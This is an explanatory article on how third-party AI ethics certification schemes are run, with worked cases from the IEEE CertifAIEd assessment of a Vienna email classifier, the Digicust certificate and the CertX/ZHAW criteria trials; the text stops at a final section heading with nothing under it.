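# Third-party certification of AI ethics: how assessments are run and scaled

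## What third-party ethics certification is and who takes part

Third-party certification of AI ethics is a procedure in which an outside body examines an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or the organisation behind it, against published ethical criteria and issues a certificate if it meets them. The criteria usually cover bias, privacy, transparency (whether people can find out how a system arrives at its outputs) and accountability (whether somebody identifiable is responsible for them). The certificate often comes with a mark, which the holder may show on a website or in a bid for a contract. Most of these schemes are voluntary, and most date from 2020 or later. By then companies, governments and professional bodies had published many lists of ethical principles for AI, and outsiders had little means of finding out who kept to them.

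Certification is much older than AI. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), which applies the management literature on certification to AI, cites as examples the EnergyStar label on household appliances, the ISO 9001 standard for quality management and the CE mark on goods sold in the European Union. A certificate can apply to a product, a process, a person or an organisation. Certificates for people are the easiest to issue in large numbers. For example, more than 500,000 people had signed up for Finland's civics course Elements of AI by 2021. But a course certificate is not evidence about the systems its holder later builds, and ethics certification usually refers to certifying systems and organisations.

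### The chain of roles

One case illustrates most of the roles in certification. TÜV SÜD, a testing and inspection company in Munich, issued its first certificate for an ethically responsible AI application to Digicust, an Austrian logistics startup. The criteria came from a scheme called IEEE CertifAIEd. IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, is the scheme owner, which writes and maintains the criteria and rules. TÜV SÜD is the certification body, which carries out assessments and issues certificates, and the person who does the examining is the assessor. Digicust is the assessed organisation, or applicant. Its AI application is the object of conformity, meaning exactly what the certificate covers. According to Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust*, the work took roughly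 a year, ended in summer 2024, and covered both technical and ethical features of the application.

The people who rely on the certificate, whom Cihon and colleagues call the audience, come last in the certification chain. They are mostly customers, sometimes regulators. A firm choosing logistics software sees a mark and perhaps an entry in a public register, and has to trust that everyone earlier in the chain did their work.

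In established industries, part of that trust rests on accreditation bodies, which check whether certification bodies are competent and impartial. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of a working group of academics, auditors and companies, gives as examples the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States, the Standards Council of Canada and the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. According to the report, a certification body will typically need accreditation before it can offer legitimate services. AI schemes differ in their use of accreditation. The American audit firm Schellman holds ANAB accreditation to certify against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, but calls itself an "authorized" auditor for AIUC-1, a private scheme for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).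 Private schemes may also use the word "accredited". The accounting firm Sensiba (2026), for example, announced full accreditation as an AIUC-1 assessor. It therefore helps to check who granted the accreditation behind a certificate.

One organisation can also fill several of these roles. The Alliance for Audited Media, an American non-profit that audits publishers' figures, wrote its own ethical AI framework, reviews applicants against it and issues the certificates. Cihon and colleagues saw a moral hazard in a similar Danish plan, under which one organisation funded by certification fees would set criteria, review applications and perform audits. IEEE divides the work further by having an authorised IEEE certifier review the finished file after the assessment, before granting the mark.

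### Who does the checking, and what kind of check it is

Specialists classify assessments by the assessor's relation to the sale. In a first-party assessment, the supplier checks its own product and declares the result, as makers of telecommunications equipment and motor vehicles routinely do. This is inexpensive but creates an obvious conflict of interest. In a second-party assessment, the buyer checks the product or hires someone to do so. A bank might send its own specialists to examine a vendor's credit-scoring model before signing a contract. The bank has good reason to be strict, but the next bank has to repeat the work, and a small firm has no specialists to send. A third-party assessor is independent of both the supplier and the buyer, and one examination can serve every buyer.

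People in the field often use "assurance", "audit" and "certification" interchangeably. Assurance is the broadest term and covers any work that gives others grounds for confidence in a claim about a system, from a laboratory test to an impact assessment. An audit examines evidence against criteria and produces findings, which may be mixed and may stay private. Certification adds a yes-or-no decision and a public statement for which the certification body is responsible. IEEE sells both certification and a separate assessment. Under its assessment licensing programme, a trained individual can review a system and the company can list it as "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" for 499 dollars a year. IEEE states that these reviews do not meet the requirements for certification. Companies can upgrade to certification for a one-time fee of 2,999 dollars. The two labels look similar to customers who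 have not read the rules.

Certificates also differ in what they cover. System certification, also called product certification, covers one AI system in a stated use. Management-system certification covers how an organisation governs its AI, including who approves a new system, how staff assess its risks, and what happens after a complaint. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for this second type. KPMG (2025), whose Swiss certification body certifies against it, describes it as the first international standard for AI management systems. Such a certificate can cover an organisation with hundreds of systems without certifying any of them individually. A company could hold one while running a recruitment tool that treats women unfairly, provided its procedures for finding and correcting such faults met the standard, whereas a small firm with no written procedures would fail even if its tool were fair.

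The Responsible AI Institute, an American non-profit, offers both types. Its RAISE Pathways programme certifies an organisation's governance, while TrustX verifies individual agents and systems, according to the institute's *Verification Badges*. The Alliance for Audited Media certifies organisations. Its *AAM Ethical AI Compliance Guide* explains that staff read a publisher's AI policies, training records and licences, and check whether the publisher labelled samples of its AI-generated content. They also check whether a publisher that trains or modifies models has controls against bias, but they do not test the models behind the content for bias.

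### Why a buyer would want a certificate

The economic case for certification starts from a difference in knowledge between seller and buyer. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 in *The Market for "Lemons"*, a paper about used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). Suppose half the cars on offer are good and half are lemons, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers would pay 10,000 dollars for a good car and 4,000 for a lemon, but they cannot tell them apart, so they offer the average, 7,000. Owners of good cars will not accept less than 8,000, so they withdraw their cars. Buyers then realise that only lemons remain, and the price falls to 4,000. Good cars stay unsold, even though both sides would have agreed to trade them at 9,000.

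Suppose an independent inspector now examines cars for a fee of 500 dollars and certifies the good ones. A certified car can sell for up to 10,000 dollars, its owner keeps up to 9,500 after the fee, and the good cars return to the market. This can work even if the inspector makes mistakes. Suppose every good car passes, every lemon's owner also applies, and a share *f* of the lemons is wrongly certified. The average certified car is then worth (10,000 + 4,000*f*) / (1 + *f*). Owners of good cars take part only if this average is at least 8,500, their minimum price plus the fee, so *f* can be at most one third. If the inspector certifies a larger share of the lemons, the good cars leave the market again, as they did without certification.

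Unlike car buyers, buyers of AI may never learn some of the qualities of what they bought. Cihon and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hidden quality. Credence attributes show up only as trends over many observations. A rejected job applicant cannot tell from one rejection whether a screening system disfavours people of her age, but an organisation with the records of thousands of applicants may be able to. Potemkin attributes, named after the sham villages of Russian legend, cannot be seen from outside even after many observations. They include whether a developer tested a system properly before release and whether it followed its own ethical principles. An assessor with access to the firm's staff and files can investigate both kinds. The assessment gives a supplier that has paid for careful testing a way to demonstrate it, whereas otherwise a careless competitor could make the same claims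 while charging less.

All of this depends on the certificate being accurate. Cihon and colleagues use the term "symbol-substance decoupling", another name for the inspector's share *f*, for cases where certified objects do not meet the criteria. They also describe "means-ends decoupling", where everyone meets the criteria but the certification does not achieve its purpose. For instance, a rule that requires developers to use a particular demographically diverse dataset may hold them back once better datasets exist.

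To guard against the first failure, the paper recommends repeated assessment, assessors who gather their own evidence, and serious consequences for failing. Existing schemes do not always impose such consequences. The Alliance for Audited Media helps applicants close the gaps it finds and names only those that pass. This makes applying less daunting, but an advertiser can learn almost nothing from a publisher's absence from the list, since the publisher may not have passed or may never have applied.

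The evidence that certification changes conduct comes from outside AI. Studies of ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, found that certified companies were more likely to have environmental practices in place, and that companies with those practices performed better. These are correlations, and well-run companies may be more willing to seek certificates. Some of the research that Cihon and colleagues cite finds that firms with higher revenues adopt certification more substantively. For AI, Cihon and colleagues relied on seven programmes and proposals, three interviews, and their own judgement. They rated self-certification of AI systems as highly feasible but weak in accuracy. They thought third-party certification of systems was harder to set up but more accurate, though their discussion calls its accuracy medium and their summary table calls it high. Malta's government launched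 a scheme of that kind in summer 2020, but nobody had applied by the time the paper appeared in May 2021.

### What ethics adds to ordinary product certification

An assessor of AI ethics has much less to rely on than a laboratory that certifies kettles. Everyone agrees that a kettle should not electrocute people, it behaves much the same in any kitchen, and a published limit sets how much current may leak.

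People disagree about what values certification should promote and who should choose them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group found that early standards for AI governance either left the meaning of "responsible" open by design or fixed it in detail that did not necessarily match public objectives. It concluded that standards committees should not settle such questions and that governments must lead. By contrast, Cihon and colleagues argue that a certification programme will sometimes have to take sides and should consult widely before it does. The disagreement is about whether a private scheme owner has any standing to choose among values on the public's behalf. The Responsible AI Institute's *Frequently asked questions* records that the institute's original scheme certified systems against the five AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. This was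 a compromise, since governments had at least agreed to those principles. But principles that general leave the hard cases open. Testing a system for racial bias, for example, often requires data about race that a strict view of privacy would forbid anyone to collect.

The effects of a system also depend on where it is used. Software that sorts incoming email does little harm when it sends a question about parking to the wrong desk. The same software could do a good deal of harm if a social services department used it to decide which pleas for help a person reads first. Malta's scheme therefore certified a system only for a particular use case. The drawback is that such a certificate no longer applies when a customer uses the system for something else.

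AI ethics also lacks agreed thresholds. IEEE, in promoting its own programme, describes the field as having "no generally accepted test or standard approach". The Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), which built a certification framework with the Swiss company CertX, reports that its researchers evaluated more than 55 metrics and 95 methods for reliability alone before making a selection. Even after choosing a metric, assessors must decide what score is good enough. American employment regulators have a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of that of the group with the highest rate, but few other ethical criteria have even a rough numerical threshold. Assessors therefore spend much of their time checking whether a developer considered a risk, made a defensible decision and wrote it down. IEEE's certification counts as system certification, yet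 IEEE's European site describes it as an assessment of ethics governance during design and implementation.

For *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a British government unit, interviewed experts from fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. In those fields, certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature, because it needs standards and assessment methods first. The CDEI warned that voluntary AI schemes might not yet be developed enough to establish trust, but it also saw a case for starting early and improving them along the way.

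### Schemes in use or on trial

Most scheme owners have started early. IEEE has granted its mark to the City of Vienna and Digicust. The Responsible AI Institute has moved from its original system certificate towards badges and TrustX, which is open only to members. According to the institute's *From AI Ambition to AI Assurance*, TrustX's healthcare track was running by August 2026 and a financial services track was to follow. In November the Responsible AI Institute (2026) added a laboratory for testing the controls on autonomous AI.

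CertX, a spin-off of the University of Fribourg, had ten employees when the large Swiss inspection group SGS bought it (SGS, 2024). CertX now bases its evaluation services on the framework developed with ZHAW, and SGS has announced an expansion of its assessment and certification work on AI and autonomous systems (SGS, 2026). In France, the national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, certifies the processes developers use to design, evaluate and maintain AI.

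The Alliance for Audited Media (AAM) certified its first company, the advertising measurement firm Integral Ad Science, in July 2025 (MediaNews4U, *Integral Ad Science becomes first to earn Ethical AI Certification from AAM*, 2025). It then opened the programme to all its publisher members at no separate charge (Alliance for Audited Media, 2026). In September, the trade magazine Editor & Publisher became the first publisher to pass. Its editor-in-chief said in AAM's announcement that the process had led the magazine to refine its practices.

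AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and deals more with security and business risk than with ethics by name. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an assessment starts by defining which of a company's agents it will cover and typically takes four to eight weeks. The American Institute of CPAs has joined the company in offering a certification (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). A month after that was reported, the financial software firm BlackLine announced that it had earned an AIUC-1 certificate (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026).

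| Scheme | Owner | Object of conformity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE CertifAIEd | IEEE | One AI system | In use; holders include the City of Vienna and Digicust |
| RAISE Pathways and TrustX | Responsible AI Institute | An organisation's governance programme (RAISE); an individual agent or system (TrustX) | Open to members; TrustX running in healthcare, other sectors planned |
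| CertX scheme | CertX, part of SGS | One AI system | Research project complete; CertX sells evaluations using the framework |
| LNE certification | LNE, France | A developer's processes for designing, evaluating and maintaining AI | Launched in 2021 |
| Ethical AI Certification | Alliance for Audited Media | A company's AI policies and practices | In use; first publisher certified in September 2026 |
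| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | An organisation's AI management system | In use; independent certification bodies issue the certificates |
| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Specified AI agents and the controls around them | In use; BlackLine certified in November 2026 |

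## How one assessment runs, from first enquiry to certificate

Outsiders can follow one assessment under IEEE's CertifAIEd scheme from start to finish. In 2021 IEEE piloted the procedure on software that sorts emails for Wien Energie, an energy supplier in Vienna. Dietmar Schabus, the data scientist who developed the software at Wien Energie's city-owned parent company, Wiener Stadtwerke, described the pilot in an article on IEEE's website. *KI in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* ("AI in public administration"; Neppel, Schabus and colleagues, 2022), a set of slides for an Austrian government event, adds a few details.

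IEEE now divides an assessment into four phases. The pilot had five steps but involved much the same work. The company described its system and supplied the evidence, while IEEE rated the risk, chose the criteria and judged the result.

| Phase | Who acts | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiry | Applicant and assessor | A description of the system, its purpose and the people it affects | An agreed scope |
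| Ethics profiling | Assessor, together with the applicant | The description, and scenarios of harm and benefit | A risk profile, which decides the criteria |
| Assessment | Applicant collects evidence; assessor comments on it | The criteria and the applicant's records | A finished file, the Case for Ethics |
| Certification | Certifier | The Case for Ethics and related material | A report and, if the system passes, a certificate, a mark and a registry entry |

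### Enquiry

The applicant first meets one or more IEEE-authorised assessors. According to IEEE's leaflet for applicants, they discuss the applicant's goals, the time and money available, and which staff will take part. The applicant then explains how the system works where people use it. IEEE's guide for developers adds that assessors want to know which decisions the system supports or takes over, and whom it might affect. By the end, the applicant and assessors should have agreed on the scope of the assessment.

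Wien Energie explained its email classifier to a panel of five IEEE experts in Vienna. Its customer service department received more than 1,000 emails a day. An employee had to skim each one and assign it to one of about 15 categories, which determined the team that would handle it. At 30 seconds per email, the sorting took a little over eight hours, one person's whole working day. After years of this, the company had several hundred thousand emails that staff had already categorised. These were good training data for a machine learning model, and the company started a project to build one in 2019. The software took over only the sorting. Someone on the responsible team still read every email, decided what to do about it and replied to the customer.

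If the assessor and the applicant leave part of a system, or one of its uses, out of the assessment's scope, the later phases will not cover it. At this point the assessor has to rely on the applicant's description, and the applicant may forget an awkward detail or prefer not to mention it.

Publicity can obscure the scope of an assessment, even when that scope was clear. In November 2021 IEEE announced that Vienna had become the first city to earn its mark. The panel had examined one email classifier, used by one department of an energy company that the city owns through Wiener Stadtwerke, rather than how the city uses AI.

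### Ethics profiling

Next, the assessor and the applicant draw up an "Ethical Risk and Reward Profile". They go through 26 values, including dignity, trust, transparency and the avoidance of discrimination. For each value, they identify concrete situations where the system could undermine or support it, and estimate how likely and how severe the effects would be. In the Vienna pilot, the expert panel did the rating. Schabus mentions that the panel rated likelihood but doesn't say whether it rated severity.

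To assess the risk to trust, for example, the panel might consider a customer who writes that she cannot pay her bill and is afraid of losing her heating. If the classifier files her email under general questions about tariffs, the wrong team opens it first and she waits longer for an answer. The panel would have to judge how often this might happen and whether it would damage her trust in the company. The damage would probably be limited, because an employee reads the email anyway and can pass it on. Schabus does not give the ratings for individual values, but the overall result was low risk, which is easy to understand given that employees still read the emails.

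The profile determines which criteria the system has to meet. At the time of the pilot there were four sets of criteria, covering transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. The panel selected only the accountability set, as the most relevant to the classifier. It covers who is responsible for a system and how they supervise it, respond to its errors and keep records.

The low-risk rating then reduced the work further, because only part of the accountability set applied. The specification for that set, which IEEE (2022) published the year after the pilot, describes three levels:

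- A low-impact system has to meet the smallest subset of the requirements.
- A medium-impact system has to meet a larger subset.
- A high-impact system has to meet all of them. This level covers any system that is likely to harm people's health, safety, security, privacy, welfare or well-being.

Wiener Stadtwerke ended up with 43 criteria. Schabus does not say how many the full accountability set contained, so an outsider cannot work out how many the low rating removed. The 2022 specification is little help because it sets out only the upper of two layers of criteria, and all eight groups of requirements in it are labelled high-impact. A company with a low-risk system could not use it to find out in advance what it would have to show.

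It is sensible to require less of an email sorter than of software that helps to diagnose patients, but doing so makes profiling the phase where a mistake matters most. The applicant supplies most of the facts and has an interest in a low rating, which means less work. IEEE's leaflet says that both parties "agree" on the values affected and on how strongly the product affects them. An assessor who thinks the applicant is playing down a risk therefore has to persuade a paying customer. If both of them overlook a risk, no later step is designed to find it, because no criterion will cover it.

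Suppose the classifier made more mistakes with emails from people who write German as a second language. Their requests would go to the wrong team more often, and they would wait longer for help. An assessor would naturally look for this pattern under the criteria on algorithmic bias. The Vienna panel considered discrimination when it rated the 26 values, and presumably thought the risk was small. But because the panel selected only accountability, the company did not have to submit evidence under the bias criteria. One of the 43 accountability criteria concerned error analysis, which could have revealed the problem, but only if somebody had thought to compare errors across groups of writers.

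The choice of criteria also affects what people can fairly say about the certificate. On an older programme page, IEEE quotes Peter Weinelt, a senior Vienna official, who says that data security and data protection must be at the forefront from the start. He says this is why the city relied on international expertise and had its program certified. Wiener Stadtwerke says the certification programme exists to ensure "transparency, privacy and more". Both statements could lead a customer to believe that the panel had checked the classifier against privacy criteria, which it had not. The panel may have had good reasons to think privacy was a smaller concern, and data protection law applied to the system in any case.

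### Assessment and the Case for Ethics

The assessor now gives the list of criteria to the applicant, who must show that the system meets each one. IEEE warns developers in its guide that this phase takes the most effort. In their slides, Neppel and colleagues describe the company's share as "einiges an Arbeit" (quite a bit of work).

Schabus gives six of the 43 criteria as examples. Three were technical: error analysis, the mitigation of false positives, and hyperparameter tuning (choosing the settings that control how a model learns). The other three concerned the organisation: human authority and autonomy, the avoidance of "inaction, delay and indifference", and the adoption of a "layered approach", which Schabus does not explain. The company therefore could not have met the criteria by testing its model alone. The article does not include the full lists of values and criteria. In a comment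 below it, a reader considering the scheme asked for the full report, or at least for those lists.

As evidence, the company collected technical documentation, software details, screenshots, data analysis results, meeting minutes and slides, strategy papers, organisation charts and role definitions. To show human authority, for instance, an applicant might submit a description of a process in which an employee reads every email, a screenshot of the button for changing a wrong category, and a document naming the person who can switch the classifier off. An assessor could reply that the screenshot proves the button exists but not that staff use it, and ask how often they correct the software. The applicant would then look for those figures or start recording them.

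During this phase, the assessor mainly explains what each requirement means and comments on the evidence, and the applicant improves the file in response. The applicant then uses an IEEE template to write the Case for Ethics, a form of assurance case, which is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Wiener Stadtwerke's claim was that it believed the system and its use to be "ethically unproblematic". Its 150-page document included a general description of the system and the evidence on all 43 criteria, an average of at most three and a half pages per criterion.

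The applicant writes the argument and selects the evidence, so the quality of the file depends a good deal on its record-keeping. A careful team that took no minutes may find it harder to prove that it discussed a risk than a careless team with a talented writer. IEEE advises developers to document their decisions as they make them rather than produce the paperwork afterwards for certification. Its 2022 specification also lists "rubber stamping", or doing the minimum needed to appear to conform, among the things that undermine accountability. An organisation can submit further documents to show that it is not doing this, including annual reports and minutes of board meetings on ethics. These are harder to improvise than a policy statement, but a determined company could also produce them for show.

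An assessor also may not be able to judge from a file how well the system performs. Schabus does not report how often the classifier chose the right category, or mention any test the panel ran itself. The experts may have seen accuracy figures, since the evidence included the company's own data analysis, but readers of the public account cannot check the result.

An assessor who has spent months explaining the criteria and suggesting better evidence knows the system well, but has also shaped the file. If a weakness remains, the assessor may have missed it or advised the applicant to leave it. IEEE's older programme page shows this overlap between advice and assessment. Its list of services includes consultation on meeting ethical goals, formal assessment, and preparation of the certification documents.

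### Why a second person makes the decision

For this reason the certifier, not the assessor, grants the certificate. The certifier independently reads the Case for Ethics and related material, and writes a report with comments on each criterion, including how far the system meets it and what the applicant could improve. If the result is satisfactory, the certifier issues the certificate, grants the mark and adds the product to IEEE's registry.

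An assessor can help an applicant understand a vague requirement because the certifier decides whether the applicant has passed. Similarly, a doctoral supervisor can give advice freely because an external examiner will read the thesis later. The certifier can also ask obvious questions that everyone on the project stopped asking months ago.

The second review has limits. IEEE describes it as a review of documents, and the certifier starts with a file that the applicant wrote to criteria the assessor selected. A certifier can spot thin evidence for a criterion much more easily than the omission of a group of customers whom nobody mentioned during profiling. To catch that kind of mistake, the certifier would have to reopen the profile and check the risk rating. IEEE's descriptions of the phase call for a comprehensive review but do not say whether that includes reopening the profile.

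Under the 2022 specification, an evaluator records whether there are critical findings on the mandatory requirements or areas that need attention, then gives an overall score from 1 to 5. A score of 3 means the system meets the baseline requirements and is normally enough to pass, though the pass mark may be higher where a requirement concerns a particularly strong risk. The overall score combines results on more detailed goals, but the specification gives no formula for combining them and allows different scales for different requirements. Two competent evaluators could therefore score the same evidence differently, especially near the pass mark.

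IEEE says less about failure. Its leaflet and guide both say that the certifier may suggest improvements, but neither describes what happens if the certifier rejects a file. Applicants receive comments throughout the assessment, so those with serious problems will probably keep revising or give up before they reach the certifier. If so, a high pass rate at the final stage would not mean much. Counting the applicants who never finished would be more useful, but a registry of certified products does not include them.

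Ali Hessami, the scheme's process architect, lists the procedure's main working documents in *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation & Certification* (2024). Besides the risk and reward profile and the Case for Ethics, they include a register of ethical issues and an "Assessment and Ethics Progression Report". The last title suggests that IEEE wants the report to guide later improvements as well as justify the decision. The applicant may learn more from being told that a criterion is only just met than from the certificate, but a buyer who sees only the mark doesn't get this detail.

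The Vienna pilot did not have this separation between assessor and certifier, as far as the public account shows. The same five experts rated the risk and later judged the evidence. A panel of five offered some protection against one person's blind spots, but nobody new to the case checked whether the panel had been right to rate the system as low risk and to choose accountability alone. IEEE also had a stake in the outcome, because this was the first real test of a scheme it hoped to offer to others.

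### What Wiener Stadtwerke said it gained

At the end of the pilot, the panel gave the company comments on each of the 43 criteria, indicating how far it considered each one fulfilled and what the company could do better. It also confirmed that the Case for Ethics justified certification. Schabus writes that the comments contained many useful pointers, and expects the experience to make further assessments easier for both the company and IEEE. Schabus does not say what the pointers were or whether the company changed the classifier because of them.

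Schabus also calls the framework "excellent" and says that it involves enough scrutiny to protect the people affected and society at large, but the article offers little to support this much larger claim. Schabus developed the system under assessment, worked for the company that wanted the certificate, and published the article on the website of the organisation that granted it. These ties don't make the description of the procedure unreliable, since a developer would know how many pages the file had and what kind of evidence IEEE requested, and the slides that Schabus later presented with Clara Neppel of IEEE give the same figures. But a developer is poorly placed to judge whether the scrutiny was strict enough. The article includes no views from customers whose emails had gone astray, or from an expert with no connection to either party, who might have disagreed.

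Even without a certificate, the classifier would have saved time by sorting the emails, so the company could give one employee more interesting work. Certification added outside criticism, a detailed record of how the system worked and who was responsible for it, and a mark that the city could publicise. The public account does not include a measure of how much any of these was worth compared with the effort of writing 150 pages.

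### The Digicust certificate

The second well-known case, TÜV SÜD's certificate for Digicust, came three years later. Digicust makes software that automates customs paperwork, where mistakes can have wider effects than a misdirected email. In its press release of October 2024, TÜV SÜD argues that ethics matters in customs clearance because unsafe or non-compliant goods must not enter the market.

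Digicust's assessment took about a year, but TÜV SÜD does not break that down by phase. Schabus gives no duration for the Vienna pilot, so the two cannot be compared for speed. A small company may need more time to assemble its records, and an assessor's first case under a new scheme is likely to take longer than later ones.

Far less information is public about what the assessors examined. The press release mentions the scheme's four criteria sets but omits which of them applied to Digicust, how TÜV SÜD rated the risk, how many criteria there were and what the assessors found. The volunteer pilot in Vienna is better documented on these points than the commercial certificate.

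It is also unclear how the parties divided the roles. TÜV SÜD says it issued the certificate and that Philipp Coution, its head of AI quality, carried out the audit. Coution appears as a lead assessor on IEEE's list of authorised assessors. When TÜV SÜD announced earlier that its staff had become the scheme's first lead assessors, it said they would guide organisations through the programme as both trainers and assessors. But the certificate carries the name of Alpesh Shah, managing director of IEEE's standards association, and refers to the organisation that did the assessment only as a "collaborator". Neither the press release nor the certificate names the certifier who, under IEEE's rules, should have independently reviewed the finished file.

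The certificate covers only version 06.2024 of one Digicust product, DEXTER IDP. Ahmad Haj Mosa, a co-founder of Digicust, made a broader claim in the press release, saying that the certification ensures "our AI solutions are trustworthy". According to the certificate, the product complied with all applicable requirements, but IEEE gives no warranty and accepts no liability in connection with the certification.

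Later product certificates, if there are any, have attracted little public notice. IEEE's page about its 2026 fees still refers readers to Schabus's article on Vienna, although the list of authorised assessors has grown to about 300 names. The assessment report would be the most useful document for Digicust's customers, since the certificate refers to it for the details of the requirements. IEEE issued that report to the applicant, so customers who want to know what Digicust had to prove about DEXTER IDP must ask the company for a copy.

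## How ethical principles become criteria that can be checked

An assessor cannot directly check whether a system is transparent or fair, so scheme owners break each principle down in steps. They begin with objectives, which state what the applicant should achieve, such as explaining the system's outputs to its users. They refine each objective into criteria that an assessor can judge, such as which users need an explanation and what kind they need. Then they name means of compliance, which are the accepted ways for an applicant to show that it has met the objective, such as processes, documents or technical tests.

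These steps are easy to follow in the scheme that ZHAW researchers built with the Swiss certification body CertX, because the researchers published the wording of several objectives and applied them to two AI models.

### Transparency, from principle to test

*Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* (Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, 2024) applies the transparency requirement in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, to a neural network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into diagnostic categories such as melanoma.

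| Objective | Means of compliance | Skin-lesion classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "Define stakeholders" | "Consider all relevant stakeholders. Document the choice." | Physicians and the developer |
| "Define necessary transparency criteria" | Document the scope, design and degree of transparency, and how much insight people need into the outputs | Explanations of single predictions for both; an explanation of the whole model for the developer |
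| "Define suitable transparency methods" | "Define suitable set of transparency methods. Justify selection." | Two methods, SHAP and CAM |

SHAP gives each part of an image a number, which is positive if that part pushed the model towards the diagnosis in question and negative if it pushed the model away. A physician can compare a map of these numbers with the signs of malignancy, since malignant lesions tend to have an asymmetric shape, a poorly defined border and irregular colour. The researchers judged that the two broadly agreed on the one melanoma shown in the paper. CAM is more useful to developers. It generates a picture of whatever most strongly activates the model's "malignant" category, and the researchers used it to tell a properly trained model from a badly configured one.

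The most ethically significant decision is in the first row, where the list of stakeholders omits the patient. Denzel and colleagues reason that the predictions may need to be explainable only to physicians, who cannot rely on a model without insight into how it works. That is defensible for a tool that assists a doctor, but a patient might disagree if the program missed her melanoma. The full scheme includes transparency objectives for people affected by a system, so an assessor would have grounds to ask why the applicant left patients out.

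In the last row, an applicant has to choose a method and justify it, but there is no pass mark for the quality of the explanations. Denzel and colleagues acknowledge that research on metrics for explanations is still lacking, and they report no test of whether physicians made better diagnoses with the maps.

*AI Assessment in Practice* (Forster, Schilling and colleagues) gives more exact instructions for simpler models. For a decision tree, the applicant can list the branches that led to each output alongside it. For a linear regression with inputs on a common scale, the applicant can name the attribute with the largest coefficient.

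Even an instruction this exact can mislead. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.8 × income and −1.1 × debt, both measured in standard deviations from the average customer. Debt has the larger coefficient. But a customer with average debt (0) and an income two standard deviations below average (−2) gets 0 from debt and −1.6 from income, so she was rejected because of her low income. A lender that followed the example literally would tell her the reason was her debt.

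### What the CertX scheme contains

To write the scheme, the researchers and CertX analysed 38 laws, standards and guidance documents. These included ISO/IEC and IEEE standards, EU legislation and the Fraunhofer Institute's guideline for assessing AI. Denzel and colleagues name guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency as one of the main precursors, since it already covered the whole life cycle of a machine learning system. Forster and colleagues count the result as follows:

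| Area | Objectives | Means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General | 5 | 14 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 |
| **Total** | **139** | **260** |

These numbers are a poor guide to how thoroughly an assessor will examine each area. Human oversight has the most objectives but barely more than one means of compliance for each, while reliability has almost three. The totals have also changed considerably. The first version covered only transparency and reliability but already had 256 means of compliance. Denzel and colleagues counted more than 230 objectives, while Forster and colleagues count 139. The researchers do not explain the difference, though they may have merged overlapping objectives.

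As in IEEE's scheme, the level of risk determines how rigorous the assessment is. The applicant rates its own system as minimal, limited or high risk under the AI Act, and the certifier verifies the rating. For human oversight, this scheme distinguishes four levels of control, from a person making every decision and using the AI only as a tool to the system handling even unexpected situations alone after people set it up.

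The technical tests came from a separate search of the research literature. Billeter, Brunner and colleagues (2024), in *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*, selected 50 of the 95 reliability methods and 35 of the metrics for trials. (Forster and colleagues describe the 95 methods as also covering transparency and security.) The team looked for methods that suited the intended applications, were fast and inexpensive enough to run, and relied on available information. Certification bodies have to consider cost, but an inexpensive method can still miss an important fault. Denzel and colleagues concede that little is known about how well such methods suit real deployments, because researchers often test them on idealised datasets.

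### Two trials

Billeter and colleagues tried out two reliability objectives on a model that detects vehicles on construction sites. They call the use case hypothetical, and they trained the model themselves on 12,963 images from public datasets.

Under the first objective, an applicant has to choose performance metrics, justify them and define the performance it expects. Billeter and colleagues set a target of more than 90% precision, averaged over seven types of vehicle. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct. They say they chose this figure "arbitrarily" because they wanted to demonstrate an assessment, not build the best possible model. They stopped training once the model passed the target on one set of images. On a separate test set, precision ranged from 75% for mobile cranes to 95% for loaders. The seven figures average 87%, below the target, but the researchers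 do not comment on this.

The choice of metric mattered more than the shortfall. The team also measured recall, the share of the vehicles present that the model finds, but set no target for it. Recall was 59% for mobile cranes and 62% for dump trucks. A model could meet a precision target and still miss four cranes in ten, which would be much worse than an occasional false alarm if the software had to warn workers about approaching vehicles.

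The second objective requires the applicant to measure how well its tests cover the conditions in which the system should work, and to define target ranges for that coverage. The researchers added simulated rain, snow, fog, sand and dust to the images at five levels of severity, as well as camera faults such as blur. The model performed significantly worse, especially when they combined several disturbances. They left target ranges for the model's performance in such conditions to a later step, so the trial could not show whether the drop was acceptable.

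Denzel and colleagues ran similar tests on the skin-lesion classifier, which they had trained on images from a public collection of 25,331. They added camera noise and changed the brightness, repeating each simulation 1,000 times for every test image. Mean accuracy fell only from 71% with mild noise to 68% with the strongest combination. But the 95% confidence interval widened from ±13 to ±35 percentage points, which would put its upper end above 100%. The average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy rose from 0.10 to 0.21. An assessor who read only the mean accuracy would have thought the model almost unaffected. The paper gives no accuracy target for this model either, so the result can't be judged as a pass or a fail.

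The researchers also validated their methods on products from industrial partners who asked to remain anonymous. Outsiders can therefore examine only the two public demonstrations, and in both, the same team built and assessed the model.

### Keeping track of the requirements and automating the tests

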